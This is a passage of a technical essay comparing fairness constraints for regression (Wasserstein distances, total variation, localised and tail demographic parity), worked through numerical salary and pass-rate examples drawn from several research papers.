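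For the eight people, a W2 limit of ε = 1 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.69 and increases prediction error by 1.93, a little over half of the increase under strict parity. Because W2 is a root-mean-square distance, individual gaps can still exceed the limit. The gap between the two highest-ranked people falls from 6 to 1.59, so a limit of 10,000 dollars on W2 leaves about 15,900 dollars between them.

The formula also gives the smallest achievable distance for a chosen limit on excess risk. If the limit is 1, then 0.25 · (D − ε)² = 1, so the smallest distance is D − 2 ≈ 1.77, which corresponds to λ ≈ 0.28. Chzhen and Schreuder show that the predictors in this family are exactly the Pareto frontier for excess risk and squared W2, meaning that no other predictor can match one of them on either measure and beat it on the other. For two groups of known size, D alone determines the whole frontier.

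The weight λ is the slope of that frontier. At λ = 0.25, a small further reduction in squared W2 distance increases the excess risk by a quarter of that reduction. A user can choose this rate directly by setting λ, which determines the remaining distance, or choose the distance by setting a tolerance, which determines the rate.

Many fairness penalties have no such formula, so finding the right weight takes trial and error. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes, in its experiments on employee performance, a penalty method that retrains the model with each weight on a grid and picks the smallest weight that satisfies the fairness constraints.

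### Squared and unsquared penalties

With the squared penalty, κ is positive for every finite λ, so the gap never closes completely. As the remaining distance d approaches zero, the penalty λ · d² falls by only 2 · λ · d per unit of distance removed, and this rate also approaches zero. The accuracy lost per unit approaches 2 · p1 · p2 · D instead, so removing the last of the gap always loses more in accuracy than it gains from the lower penalty.

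An unsquared penalty, μ · W2, behaves differently because each unit of distance costs μ however small the distance already is. For any remaining distance d, the least costly way to reach it is still to shrink all rank gaps in proportion. The problem reduces to choosing the d that minimises

p1 · p2 · (D − d)² + μ · d.

The solution is d = D − μ/(2 · p1 · p2) for as long as that is positive, and zero afterwards. Exact parity thus arrives at a finite weight:

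μ = 2 · p1 · p2 · D.

For the eight people this is 1.89, and it falls to 0.36 if B's share is 5%. Unlike λ, μ is in the same units as the prediction.

*Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, states the general principle behind the finite weight. If a penalty grows in proportion to the violation of a constraint, minimising the penalised loss gives exactly the constrained solution once the weight exceeds the constraint's multiplier. The multiplier is the rate at which the loss would fall if the constraint were slightly looser. For strict parity, this rate is the absolute value of the derivative of p1 · p2 · (D − ε)² at ε = 0, which is again 2 · p1 · p2 · D.

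For one fixed population, the squared penalty, the unsquared penalty and the tolerance all select from the same predictors, and only the setting that selects each predictor differs. The choice of rule matters when someone picks a setting once and applies it to several populations, or to the same one year after year. Suppose each rule is set to leave a distance of 1.89 for the eight people, and is then applied with the same setting to other pairs of equally large groups.

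| Original W2 distance | Left by squared penalty, λ = 0.25 | Left by unsquared penalty, μ = 0.94 | Left by tolerance, ε = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.77 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.11 | 1.89 |

The squared penalty removes a fixed share of any gap, while the unsquared penalty removes a fixed amount, which eliminates small gaps but barely reduces large ones. A tolerance leaves small gaps unchanged and sharply reduces large ones. Of the two penalties, only the unsquared one can produce exact parity, but it is a poor standing rule if the aim is to prevent large disparities.

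### Capping the gap relative to where it started

Chzhen and Schreuder require unfairness, measured by squared distances, to be at most a fraction α of its original value, and they call this rule relative improvement. With two groups, α = κ², so the best predictor is √α · η + (1 − √α) · f0.

Their proof works for any number of groups and does not go rank by rank. Let V be the root-mean-square distance from the groups' original distributions to their barycentre, which is 1.89 for the eight people. A predictor that meets the limit leaves its groups at a distance of at most √α · V from their own new barycentre. By the triangle inequality, the distance the groups have moved plus the distance remaining is at least the distance from the original distributions to the new barycentre. That distance is at least V, because no distribution is closer to the original ones than the original barycentre.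 The groups must therefore have moved at least (1 − √α) · V, and moving each of them straight towards the original barycentre achieves this minimum. Squaring gives the same result as before, that the relaxed limit adds (1 − √α)² times as much squared error as strict parity.

By contrast, when there are more than two groups and every pair must satisfy a W2 tolerance, Wang and colleagues have no closed formula and compute the solution numerically. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses the interpolation formula to relax a different criterion, a causal one that requires parity among people with the same underlying ability.

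Chzhen and Schreuder prefer a relative limit because α is easy to interpret, unlike a tolerance on, say, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. But a relative limit also allows a firm that starts with a larger gap to keep a larger one. With α = 0.25, a firm whose W2 distance is 3.77 complies once it reaches 1.89, while a firm that starts at 0.4 has to get down to 0.2. The first firm's remaining gap is almost five times the second firm's original gap. A relative limit is therefore better suited to exploring the options for one model than to setting a standard for many.

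### How much does a little relaxation save?

Setting α = 1/2 halves the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor. This raises prediction error by only (1 − √0.5)² of the increase that strict parity would cause, which Chzhen and Schreuder give as about 8.5%. They find it striking that error rises steeply only near strict parity, so that even a mild relaxation noticeably improves accuracy.

The trade-off looks less favorable in dollars. Because 71% of every rank gap remains, the difference between the two highest-ranked people falls only from 60,000 dollars to about 42,400. Most people who heard that a method had halved the pay gap would expect a difference of 30,000 dollars, which requires κ = 0.5 and causes 25% of the accuracy loss under strict parity.

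Xu and Strohmer (2022), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, measure the loss of accuracy by the root-mean-square change in predictions and the disparity by the root-mean-square W2 distance between pairs of groups. On these scales, the frontier for two groups is a straight line, so removing half of the gap causes half the accuracy loss of removing all of it.

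| Share of W2 kept | Share of squared W2 kept | Excess risk, as a share of the strict cost | Root-mean-square change, as a share of the strict one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 90% |
| 25% | 6% | 56% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 71% | 50% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 10% |

The choice of columns can make the trade-off look much better or worse, but it doesn't change the trade-off itself, because each row describes a single predictor. According to the second and third columns, allowing back 1% of the unfairness avoids 19% of the accuracy loss. According to the first and third, avoiding the same 19% requires allowing back 10% of the gap. According to the first and last, allowing back 10% of the gap avoids 10% of the loss.

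If mean squared error is the right measure of accuracy, part of the claimed advantage of relaxing parity is real. The first 10% cut in the gap adds only 1% of the error that strict parity would add, while the last 10% adds 19%. Someone who regards a small remaining gap as harmless should therefore stop short of strict parity. But when the remaining gap is small, the share of added error avoided is about twice the share of the gap that remains, a much smaller benefit than the figures for the squared distance suggest.

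These percentages also leave out the noise that no predictor can remove. Suppose that noise contributes 10 to the mean squared error in the example. Strict parity then raises the total from 10 to 13.56, or by 36%, and keeping half of the gap raises it to 10.89, or by 9%. If the noise contributes 100, the increases are only 3.6% and 0.9%, and an analyst who looks only at total error might see little reason to relax parity.

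## How does the choice of distance decide whose predictions change?

With squared W2 as the penalty, every rank gap shrinks by the same factor. Other distances concentrate the adjustment on different people. If one rank gap becomes slightly smaller, W1, the average absolute gap, falls by the same amount whichever gap it was. Squared W2 falls more if the gap was large. W-infinity falls only if that gap alone was the largest, and total variation falls only if two predictions become identical.

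For two groups and squared error, Wang and colleagues derive the best group-aware predictor under a limit on each of three Wasserstein distances in turn. All three solutions keep the weighted average of the two groups' predictions at each rank and differ only in the gap that remains. Whichever distance is used, reducing the gap at a rank from G to g adds p1 · p2 · (G − g)² to the squared error at that rank.

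| Limit on | Remaining gap, if the original gap is G |
|---|---|
| W2 | κ · G |
| W1 | G − t, or zero if G is smaller than t |
| W-infinity | G, or ε if G is larger than ε |

Where group B is ahead, the same rules apply with the signs reversed.

### W1 takes the same amount off every gap

Under W1, the problem at each rank is to minimise

p1 · p2 · (G − g)² + μ · |g|,

where μ is the price of a unit of W1. For a positive gap, setting the derivative to zero gives g = G − t, with t = μ/(2 · p1 · p2). If G is below t, the best choice is g = 0. Statisticians call this rule soft-thresholding. When the user sets a tolerance instead of a price, t is the number that brings the average remaining gap down to the tolerance.

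For the eight people, a W1 tolerance of 1.5 gives t = 2. The gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 0, 2 and 4, which average 1.5. Group A's predictions become 1.5, 3, 6 and 9, and group B's become 1.5, 3, 4 and 5. The excess risk is 0.25 · (1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 ≈ 0.81.

The lower half of each group now has exact parity, but the two highest-ranked people are still $40,000 apart. If a pay gap consists mostly of small differences, with the rest among a few top earners, a W1 limit removes the small differences entirely and leaves most of the large ones.

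Group sizes matter here as they do under W2. With equal groups, μ = 1 gives the threshold of 2. If B is 5% of the population, the same μ gives a threshold of about 10.5, which exceeds every gap in the example and so produces strict parity. With a tolerance instead of μ, the remaining gaps do not depend on the group shares.

### W-infinity changes only the largest gaps

A W-infinity limit of 3 leaves gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 3. Group A's predictions become 2, 4, 6.5 and 8.5, and group B's become 1, 2, 3.5 and 5.5. Four of the eight people keep their original predictions, and the excess risk is 0.25 · (1 + 9)/4 ≈ 0.63.

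Wang and colleagues ran two simulations that show when a cap of this kind changes only some predictions. Both used two groups of equal size, five input features and random forest models. In the first, the groups differed at nearly all ranks, so every rule changed a broad part of each distribution. In the second, one group also got a bonus of 3 points whenever the first feature exceeded 1, which widened the gap mainly among high predictions. In a representative run of this simulation, capping the gap at half its original maximum left predictions unchanged at about 62% of ranks.

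The cap also had the lowest mean squared error in that simulation when each distance was limited to half its original value, at 1.42 compared with 1.72 for W1 and 1.75 for W2. The order is the same for the eight people, where halving W-infinity adds 0.63 to the error, halving W1 adds 0.69 and halving W2 adds 0.89. This doesn't make capping a more efficient way to achieve fairness, because halving the largest gap is a different requirement from halving the average one.

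All three Wasserstein rules preserve each person's rank within their own group. Wang and colleagues prove this from the fact that, under all three rules, the remaining gap between the groups never changes by more than the original gap did between any two ranks. For example, if group A's original prediction rises by 3 between two ranks and group B's rises by 1, each group's new prediction rises by at least 1. They also prove that each new prediction lies between the two groups' original predictions at that rank.

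### Total variation merges a pair or leaves it alone

Moving two predictions closer together without making them equal does nothing for total variation. It only loses accuracy. Generali Lince and colleagues show that the best predictor therefore treats each matched pair, one person from each group, in one of two ways. If their original predictions are h1 and h2, then

- both receive p1 · h1 + p2 · h2 if p1 · p2 · (h1 − h2)² ≤ λ;
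- both keep their original predictions otherwise.

The left-hand side of the condition is the accuracy lost by merging the pair, and λ is the penalty for keeping it apart. The best matching minimises the average of the smaller of these two amounts.

With λ = 5 and equal groups, merging is worthwhile for pairs up to √20 ≈ 4.47 (about 44,700 dollars) apart. The best matching for the eight people is as follows.

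| Member of A | Partner in B | Cost of merging | Cost incurred | New predictions (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.5, 5.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 20.25 | 5 | 10, 1 |

Group A's predictions are now 2, 3.5, 5.5 and 10, and group B's are 1, 2, 3.5 and 5.5. The excess risk is 2.5/4 ≈ 0.63, and total variation falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

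This matching pairs A's highest prediction with B's lowest. Under squared distance that would be the worst possible choice, because the penalty keeps growing as partners get further apart. Here the penalty for a pair is capped at 5. B's nearest prediction to A's 10 is 4, which is too far away to merge with it, so the 10 incurs a penalty of 5 whichever partner it gets. Its best partner is therefore B's 1, which is the farthest from A's other predictions. That leaves B's 4 free to merge with A's 7, and B's 3 with A's 4.

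If the same merge-or-leave rule were applied to pairs of equal rank, the predictions would be 1.5, 3, 5 and 10 in group A and 1.5, 3, 5 and 4 in group B. Total variation would again be 0.25, but the excess risk would be 1.31, more than twice as high. B's highest-ranked member would also get a lower prediction than the member ranked just below. The best matching never reverses the order within a group. If a merged member had moved past an unmerged member of the same group, the unmerged member would have been closer to the partner, and merging those two instead would have added less risk.

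The predictions change in jumps as λ rises. Below 2.5, nobody's prediction changes, because A's 2 and 4 already match predictions in B exactly and no further merger would reduce the gap enough to justify the lost accuracy. Between 2.5 and 11.75, the solution is the one in the table. Above 11.75, it is strict parity, and the excess risk jumps from 0.63 to 3.56. In a large population, the jumps in the total are smaller, but each person's prediction still either merges with another or stays the same. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in two groups and found that intermediate weights split each group's predictions into separate clusters.

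The jumps can also separate people whose predictions were equal. The member of A and the member of B who both start at 4 count as an exact match while λ is below 2.5. At λ = 5 they have other partners, and their predictions are 3.5 and 5.5. Separating them reduces the penalty on non-identical predictions because it makes an additional match possible elsewhere.

Chzhen and Schreuder object that multiplying every prediction by a constant greater than 1 widens every gap but leaves total variation unchanged. This also means that the effect of a fixed λ changes as salaries grow. If all eight salaries doubled and λ stayed at 5, each merger would lose four times as much accuracy, and the best predictor would leave every salary unchanged. The effect of λ also depends on group size. With B at 5% of the population and λ still at 5, pairs up to about 10.3 apart are worth merging, which is enough for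 strict parity in the example.

### The same accuracy loss under four distances

The W-infinity cap of 3 and the total variation penalty of 5 have the same excess risk, 0.625 before rounding. A W1 threshold of 1.73 and a κ of 0.58 under W2 match it, so the four distances can be compared directly.

| Rule | Group A | Group B | W1 | W2 | W-infinity | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2, 4, 7, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.25 | 3.77 | 6 | 0.5 |
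| W2 | 1.79, 3.58, 6.16, 8.74 | 1.21, 2.42, 3.84, 5.26 | 1.89 | 2.19 | 3.49 | 1 |
| W1 | 1.5, 3.13, 6.13, 9.13 | 1.5, 2.87, 3.87, 4.87 | 1.70 | 2.42 | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| W-infinity | 2, 4, 6.5, 8.5 | 1, 2, 3.5, 5.5 | 2.25 | 2.40 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 2, 3.5, 5.5, 10 | 1, 2, 3.5, 5.5 | 2.25 | 2.62 | 4.5 | 0.25 |

Each rule necessarily does best on its own distance, but the W2 adjustment also doubles total variation. It changes each person's prediction by a different amount, so the groups' shared predictions of 2 and 4 no longer match. An auditor who measured total variation before and after would conclude that the adjustment had made the model less fair, even though the W2 gap had shrunk by 42%.

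Group B's predictions are the same in the last two rows, so the two rules differ only in whose predictions they lower in group A. The cap lowers the predictions for the two highest earners by 5,000 and 15,000 dollars. Total variation lowers the predictions for the two people in the middle of the group by the same amounts and leaves the highest earner's prediction unchanged.

### Do the philosophical labels fit?

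Generali Lince and colleagues interpret these differences as two philosophies of fairness. They call the W2 penalty egalitarian because it spreads the burden of inequality across the whole population, changing everyone's prediction a little so that no small group faces a massive disparity. They call total variation sufficientarian because it produces equality for as many people as possible but leaves full inequality at the extremes.

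The second label is hard to defend. Sufficientarianism is the view that justice requires people to have enough. Chung (2016) explains in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt opposed economic egalitarianism and defined having enough as reasonable contentment, which doesn't depend on comparison with others. Total variation depends only on differences between predictions, so adding 100 to every prediction changes neither it nor the resulting mergers, even though everyone might then have plenty. The threshold in the rule limits the distance between two people and sets no minimum for anyone.

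Suppose that each of the eight people needs at least 3. Before any adjustment, three people fall short, by a total of 4: A's lowest by 1, and B's two lowest by 2 and 1. The total variation rule leaves all three unchanged. The person with the least, B's 1, is one of the two people the best matching leaves unmatched. For the same loss of accuracy, the W2 rule reduces the total shortfall to 3.58 and the W1 rule reduces it to 3.13. That ordering depends on the example, where the gaps at the bottom are small enough for W1 to close, but nothing in the definition of total variation favours people below a minimum, whatever the example.

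A sufficientarian penalty could instead equal λ times the average amount by which predictions fall below 3, ignoring group membership and any differences above that level. Total variation is closer to a count of people who have no counterpart in the other group with the same prediction. Lowering that count with the least loss of accuracy means helping the people whose predictions are already close to a match.

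The egalitarian label fits W2 better, but only for equality between groups at equal ranks. The W2 penalty does not account for inequality within a group. Strict parity nearly doubles the standard deviation of group B's predictions, from 1.12 to 2.07, which an egalitarian about individuals might well dislike. The penalty also does not distinguish between lowering one group's predictions and raising the other's. Cutting A's highest prediction from 10 to 4 closes the gap at that rank as fully as raising B's from 4 to 10. The two groups meet in between only because of the accuracy term.

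The burden is also unequal. At κ = 0.5, each of the two highest-ranked people moves by 1.5 and each of the two lowest-ranked by 0.25. W1 spreads the burden more evenly, since everyone whose gap exceeds the threshold moves by the same amount when the groups are equally large. W-infinity directly serves the aim of sparing a few people a massive disparity, while W2 allows a large gap at one rank as long as the others are small. When the groups differ in size, all of these rules put most of the movement on the smaller group.

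So the mathematics supports the contrast that Generali Lince and colleagues draw between gradual, universal adjustment and all-or-nothing adjustment, but not the moral theories attached to it. Someone choosing a distance would do better to consider whose predictions should change than which moral theory to adopt.

### Three or more groups

Two groups have only one gap between them at each rank, but three groups have three, so the user has to decide whether to control the average gap or the largest.

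Controlling the average, as Chzhen and Schreuder's measure does, keeps the simple solution. At each rank, the problem is to minimise

∑ ps · (Qs − qs)² + λ · ∑ ps · (qs − m)²,

where ps is the share of group s, Qs and qs are its old and new predictions, and m is the weighted average of the new ones. The solution keeps the old weighted average and multiplies every group's distance from it by 1/(1 + λ). One factor therefore applies to every group, every rank and every pair, however many groups there are.

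Xu and Strohmer picture this as three points moving in straight lines towards their common average. The triangle they form shrinks but keeps its shape. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) also measures disparity by the average distance between pairs of groups, and its best trade-offs follow the same path to the barycentre.

A limit on every pair of groups changes the shape of the triangle. Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted average at each rank stays the same, as it does with two groups, but the rest of the solution depends on which pairs exceed the limit. For W-infinity, one places an interval of width ε at each rank so that moving each group's prediction to the nearest point inside it leaves the weighted average unchanged. W1 and W2 generally require a numerical solution, because a smaller gap at one rank can offset a larger gap at another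 and nobody knows in advance which pairs will reach the limit.

In one simulation, three groups with shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 had the same distribution of inputs and the same slopes, but intercepts of 1, 3 and 5. The gaps between groups are then the same at every rank, so in the underlying population W1, W2 and W-infinity are equal, and a short calculation gives the exact solutions.

| Rule | Smallest group (20%) | Middle group (30%) | Largest group (50%) | Largest gap | Excess risk |
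|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Average-distance penalty, half of each gap kept | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Limit of 2 on every pair | 2.43 | 3 | 4.43 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Strict parity | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 2.44 |

Both relaxed rules halve the largest gap. The average-distance penalty changes predictions for all three groups, while the pairwise limit doesn't change the middle group's, which were already within 2 of both others. The pairwise limit therefore loses slightly less accuracy. Under it, the middle group starts halfway between the smallest and largest groups but ends up closer to the smallest.

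Under the pairwise limit, the smallest group's predictions move by 1.43 and the largest group's by 0.57, in inverse proportion to the groups' shares. In the simulation, where Wang and colleagues estimated everything from a sample of 3,000 people, they moved by 1.58 and 0.54. The error was 3.67 under strict parity, 1.78 with the half-gap limit and 1.14 with no effective limit, so the half-gap limit recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost under strict parity.

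In the exact calculation, the middle group's predictions also change once the limit falls below 1.2, or 30% of the original largest gap. The smallest and middle groups then receive the same predictions, while the largest group stays at the permitted distance from both. With a limit of 1, for example, the predictions are 3.1, 3.1 and 4.1. In the simulation, the same change occurred at about a third of the original gap. The average-distance penalty never merges two groups before the third, because it shrinks all gaps by the same proportion.

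Wang and colleagues also offer a simpler rule that can be written as a formula. It keeps every group within ε/2 of the original barycentre, so no two groups can be more than ε apart. In the example, setting ε to 2 gives predictions of 2.6, 3 and 4.6, with an excess risk of 0.59, which is slightly higher than necessary. The rule also raises the average prediction from 3.6 to 3.72, which matters if the predictions have to fit a budget.

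The choice between an average and a pairwise limit matters most for very small groups. Suppose two groups, each with 49.5% of the population, have predictions centred on 5, and a third group, with 1%, has predictions centred on 1. The root-mean-square distance from the barycentre is √(0.01 · 0.99 · 4²) ≈ 0.4, or 4,000 dollars, although the small group's predictions are centred 40,000 dollars below everyone else's. A limit of 0.4 on this average would require no change. A limit of 1 on every pair would raise the small group's predictions by 2.97 and lead to an excess risk of only 0.09.

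Comparing each small group only with the majority can also miss the largest gap. Wang and colleagues predicted incomes from 2018 census survey data for White, Black and Asian adults in California. White adults made up about three quarters of the sample, but at every tolerance tested, the largest gap was between Black and Asian adults.

These results do not yet have a counterpart for total variation. Generali Lince and colleagues solve the problem only for two groups, because more groups would require matching people from all of them at once, and they leave that case open.

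## Does a small gap between groups protect people at a cut-off?

Lenders, employers and hospitals often make yes-or-no decisions by comparing a prediction with a cut-off. A small Wasserstein distance between groups may not protect anyone in these decisions. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 50.0 to 50.2 in group A and from 49.8 to 50.0 in group B, and that passing requires a score above 50. The gap between the groups is 0.2 at every rank, so W1, W2 and W-infinity all equal 0.2, or 0.4% of a typical score. Yet everyone in A passes and everyone in B fails. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference in pass rates over all cut-offs, is therefore 1, its maximum.

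The squared W2 penalty shrinks every rank gap by the same factor, and this shrinks the difference in pass rates only by that factor. With equally large groups and κ = 0.5, 75% of A and 25% of B pass. At κ = 0.1, the W2 distance falls to 0.02, but the pass rates still differ by 10 percentage points, at 55% and 45%.

### How tightly are the scores packed?

Chzhen and Schreuder prove a bound that links the two kinds of distance. Their measure of unfairness, U, equals p1 · p2 · W2² for two groups. The bound is

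KS unfairness ≤ (1 / smallest group share) · √(8C) · U^(1/4).

The left-hand side adds up each group's Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the whole population. With two groups, this sum equals the distance between them. C is the weighted average of the groups' highest densities, where density means the share of a group per unit of score. Because of the fourth root, cutting W2 to a quarter only halves the bound.

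In the example, each group's scores fit within 0.2 points, so the density is 5 per point. With equally sized groups, U is 0.01 and the bound is 2 · √40 · 0.316 = 4, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 1. If B is 5% of the population, the bound rises to 26. If each group is instead spread evenly over 20 points and B still trails A by 0.2, W2 is unchanged, but the density is 0.05, the bound for equally sized groups is 0.4, and pass rates never differ by more than one percentage point. Whether a gap of 0.2 is small therefore depends on how much scores vary within each group, not on how large the scores are.

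A short calculation shows how density enters. Suppose that the share of B at or below some cut-off exceeds the share of A by k, and that neither group's density is above C anywhere. Then there is a stretch of ranks of width k in which A's predictions are above the cut-off and B's are at or below it. At a distance s into that stretch, A's prediction must be at least s/C above the cut-off and B's at least (k − s)/C below it, since neither group can be packed more tightly. The rank gap is thus at least k/C throughout the stretch, which gives

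k ≤ C · W-infinity and k ≤ (C · W2)^(2/3).

Both bounds equal 1 in the example. They are tighter than the published bound but cover only two groups. When C is 5, a W-infinity limit of 0.02 is enough to keep the groups' pass rates within 10 percentage points of each other at every cut-off. A W2 limit would have to be about 0.006, because under W2 the remaining gap can concentrate at the ranks around one cut-off. The published bound would require a W2 limit of 0.000125.

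Chzhen and Schreuder point out that the constant in the bound depends on the predictor. A tolerance that protects people under one model may therefore fail under another whose scores bunch together. The bound doesn't apply to tied predictions, such as those of a decision tree, because they have no density. If everyone in group A gets 50.001 and everyone in group B gets 50, W2 is 0.001, but a cut-off between the two scores passes all of A and none of B.

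### Fixing the shares at chosen scores

A more direct remedy is to require parity where the decisions fall. US lending audits usually compare approval and denial rates at the cut-offs in use, as Charpentier and colleagues note. For their localised parity, the user chooses scores z1, …, zM and target shares ℓ1, …, ℓM, and the predictor must satisfy

P[f ≤ zm | group s] = ℓm for every group s and every m.

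When each group's predictions have positive density around zm, this constraint is the same as placing the ℓm quantile at zm in every group. It applies to the share of each group below zm, so it works however tightly the scores are packed.

To solve the problem, Charpentier and colleagues allow only K evenly spaced predictions between −H and H, where H is a bound on the outcomes. They then attach a charge τ, a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. For a person in group s with unconstrained prediction η, the best predictor picks the grid value y that minimises

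ps · (y − η)² + (the sum of τs,m over every m with y ≤ zm).

A positive charge penalises leaving a member of group s at or below zm, and a negative charge rewards it. The charges minimise a convex function whose slope in each charge is the target share minus the actual share. At the minimum these slopes are zero, so every constraint holds.

Suppose that the groups in the example are equally large, the grid is very fine, and half of each group must score above 50. The charge is then 0.005 for B and −0.005 for A. Lifting a member of B from 49.9 to the cut-off adds a weighted squared error of 0.5 · 0.1² = 0.005, which equals the charge, so everyone in B above 49.9 moves to just over 50 and the rest stay where they are. In A, everyone below 50.1 drops to 50. The excess risk is 0.0017, a sixth of the 0.01 under full parity.

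The grid itself loses little accuracy. If the chosen scores are on the grid, rounding a prediction up to the next grid value never carries it across one of them, so the shares stay as required. Charpentier and colleagues prove that the extra squared error is at most 6H²/(K − 1), which approaches zero as the grid gets finer. This bound is very cautious. In their simulation H is 100 and K is 201, so the bound is 300, but the grid step is only 1 and rounding can add at most 1 to the root-mean-square distance from η. However, a finer grid needs more data to set the charges accurately. They suggest making K about the cube root of the number of people used for calibration, which would give only 16 values for 4,000 people.

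They also propose two variants. One drops the target shares and only requires each group to have the same share below zm as the whole population. The charges at each score then sum to zero across groups, as they happen to do in the example. If every grid value is a chosen score, this variant becomes full parity on the grid. The other requires parity throughout an interval of scores and fixes the shares at its two ends. In practice, it uses finely spaced scores inside the interval.

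If the share of people who pass is not fixed in advance, it depends on which adjustment loses the least accuracy. If B is 5% of the population in the example, 95% of people pass before any adjustment. The common pass rate that loses the least accuracy is about 81%, so equalising the rates this way reduces the number of people who pass. An employer or lender with a set number of places has to fix the share in advance.

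Fixing the share of each group that scores above the cut-off can reduce accuracy more than full parity does. In the example, requiring half of each group to score above 60 would give an excess risk of about 50, thousands of times that of full parity. The variant that leaves the shares free can never lose more accuracy than full parity, because full parity already satisfies it.

Charpentier and colleagues tested their rules on 30 simulated datasets of 4,000 people, with about half in each group. Two features, X1 and X2, were spread evenly from 0 to 10. Group A's expected outcome was 5 · X1 + 3 · X2 + 20, and group B's was higher by 15 + 2 · (X1 − 5)². The original predictions came from a decision tree. The target shares were 25%, 50% and 75%, and the matching scores were the quartiles of everyone's predictions, of A's or of B's. Using one group's quartiles forces the other group to match them,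 which can increase the error when the groups' quartiles are far apart. As the constraints covered more scores, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance fell and the error rose.

This simulation is harder to interpret because it clips outcomes and predictions at 100, and about 28% of group B has an expected outcome above that. Many members of B therefore end up with almost the same top score, and the gap the methods have to close is smaller than the formula implies.

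The test on real data used the same US crime data as Feng and colleagues and split the communities into groups of 1,032 and 962 by their proportion of African-American residents. The original predictions came from LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. Localised constraints narrowed the gaps around the chosen scores and typically lost less accuracy than full parity.

### Parity above a threshold

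Sometimes only high predictions matter. A hospital may give intensive monitoring to patients with a high predicted risk, and a housing agency may consider only its top-ranked applicants. For such cases, Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require parity at every score from a threshold c upwards. A predictor meets their definition for a threshold c and a share r if

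- P[f ≤ t | group s] is the same for every group at every t ≥ c, and
- P[f ≤ c | group s] = r for every group.

The same share of each group, 1 − r, then has predictions above c, and those predictions have the same distribution in each group. Below c, the distributions may differ in any way.

The best predictor depends on a person's rank u within their own group. If u is at most r, the person keeps the unconstrained prediction, capped at c. If u is above r, everyone at rank u gets the same value, whatever their group. That value is the weighted average of the groups' predictions at rank u, or c if that is higher. As under strict parity, this follows because the squared error splits into a separate problem at each rank.

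When the weighted average at rank r is below c, the rule has to raise some people's predictions above c by as little as possible. No exact best predictor exists in this case, because there is no smallest number above c. Le Nhat and colleagues therefore raise these predictions to c plus a small amount (0.00001 in their experiments), which has almost no effect on the error.

The simulation had three features, each following a standard normal distribution. The expected outcome was 3 · (x1 + x2 + x3 + S), where S is 1 if x1 is positive and 0 if x1 is negative, and the noise had a variance of 1. The adjustment was calibrated on 10,000 people and tested on another 10,000. Lowering the threshold, so that parity covered more of the distribution, raised the mean squared error and reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

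One can calculate how much accuracy tail parity saves because the simulation is fully specified. The two groups are the same size, their average predictions differ by 7.8, and both distributions are very close to normal.

| Rule | Above 0 (S = 0 / S = 1) | Above 5 (S = 0 / S = 1) | Added mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 30% / 88% | 5% / 53% | 0 |
| Parity above 5, r = 0.87 | 30% / 88% | 13% / 13% | 3.7 |
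| Parity above 5, r = 0.71 | 30% / 88% | 29% / 29% | 4.8 |
| Parity above 0, r = 0.5 | 50% / 50% | 22% / 22% | 9.7 |
| Full parity | 63% / 63% | 22% / 22% | 15.2 |

Parity above 0 with r = 0.5, the setting Le Nhat and colleagues use in their illustrations, avoids a little over a third of the accuracy loss from full parity. Parity above 5 avoids between two thirds and three quarters of that loss.

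The two rows for a threshold of 5 differ in how r is chosen. Le Nhat and colleagues offer a version that picks the r with the lowest error, here r = 0.87. This cuts the share of the whole population above 5 from 29% to 13%. Capping a prediction at 5 adds less error than averaging across groups unless the prediction is far above 5, so the method reaches parity mainly by lowering predictions in the higher group to 5. In a hospital, this would mean monitoring fewer patients, and if the risk predictions were accurate, many of the patients dropped would need monitoring. Setting r to 0.71 keeps the total at 29% and adds only 1.1 to the error. Anyone who uses the automatic choice should at least check how many people remain above the threshold.

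The rule also makes predictions jump at rank r. With a threshold of 0 and r = 0.5, about 38% of the higher group gets a prediction of exactly 0. Someone in that group just below the median falls from about 5.3 to 0, while someone just above it gets about 1.5. Le Nhat and colleagues' histograms have the same pattern, with predictions clustered around the threshold in one group and an empty stretch below it in the other.

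They also used three real datasets: grades of 22,342 law students, of whom 1,701 were non-white; the same crime data; and house values in 20,640 Californian census areas. For the house values, the "sensitive" groups were north and south, so this tests the method on a gap that nobody regards as discrimination. In each of 20 runs per dataset, they held out 20% of the data for testing, trained a random forest on 70% of the rest and calibrated the adjustment on the remainder. As in the simulation, varying the threshold produced a continuous range of predictors between the unadjusted model and full parity.

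### When the cut-off moves

Cut-offs change for ordinary reasons, such as a smaller budget or a rise in applications. In the example with scores around 50, the groups are equally large, and localised and tail parity both put half of each group above 50. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 is enough to make the methods give different results.

| Rule | Pass at 49.95 (A / B) | Pass at 50 (A / B) | Pass at 50.05 (A / B) | Excess risk |
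|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 100% / 25% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 0% | 0 |
| W2 penalty, κ = 0.5 | 100% / 50% | 75% / 25% | 50% / 0% | 0.0025 |
| Localised parity at 50 | 100% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 0% | 0.0017 |
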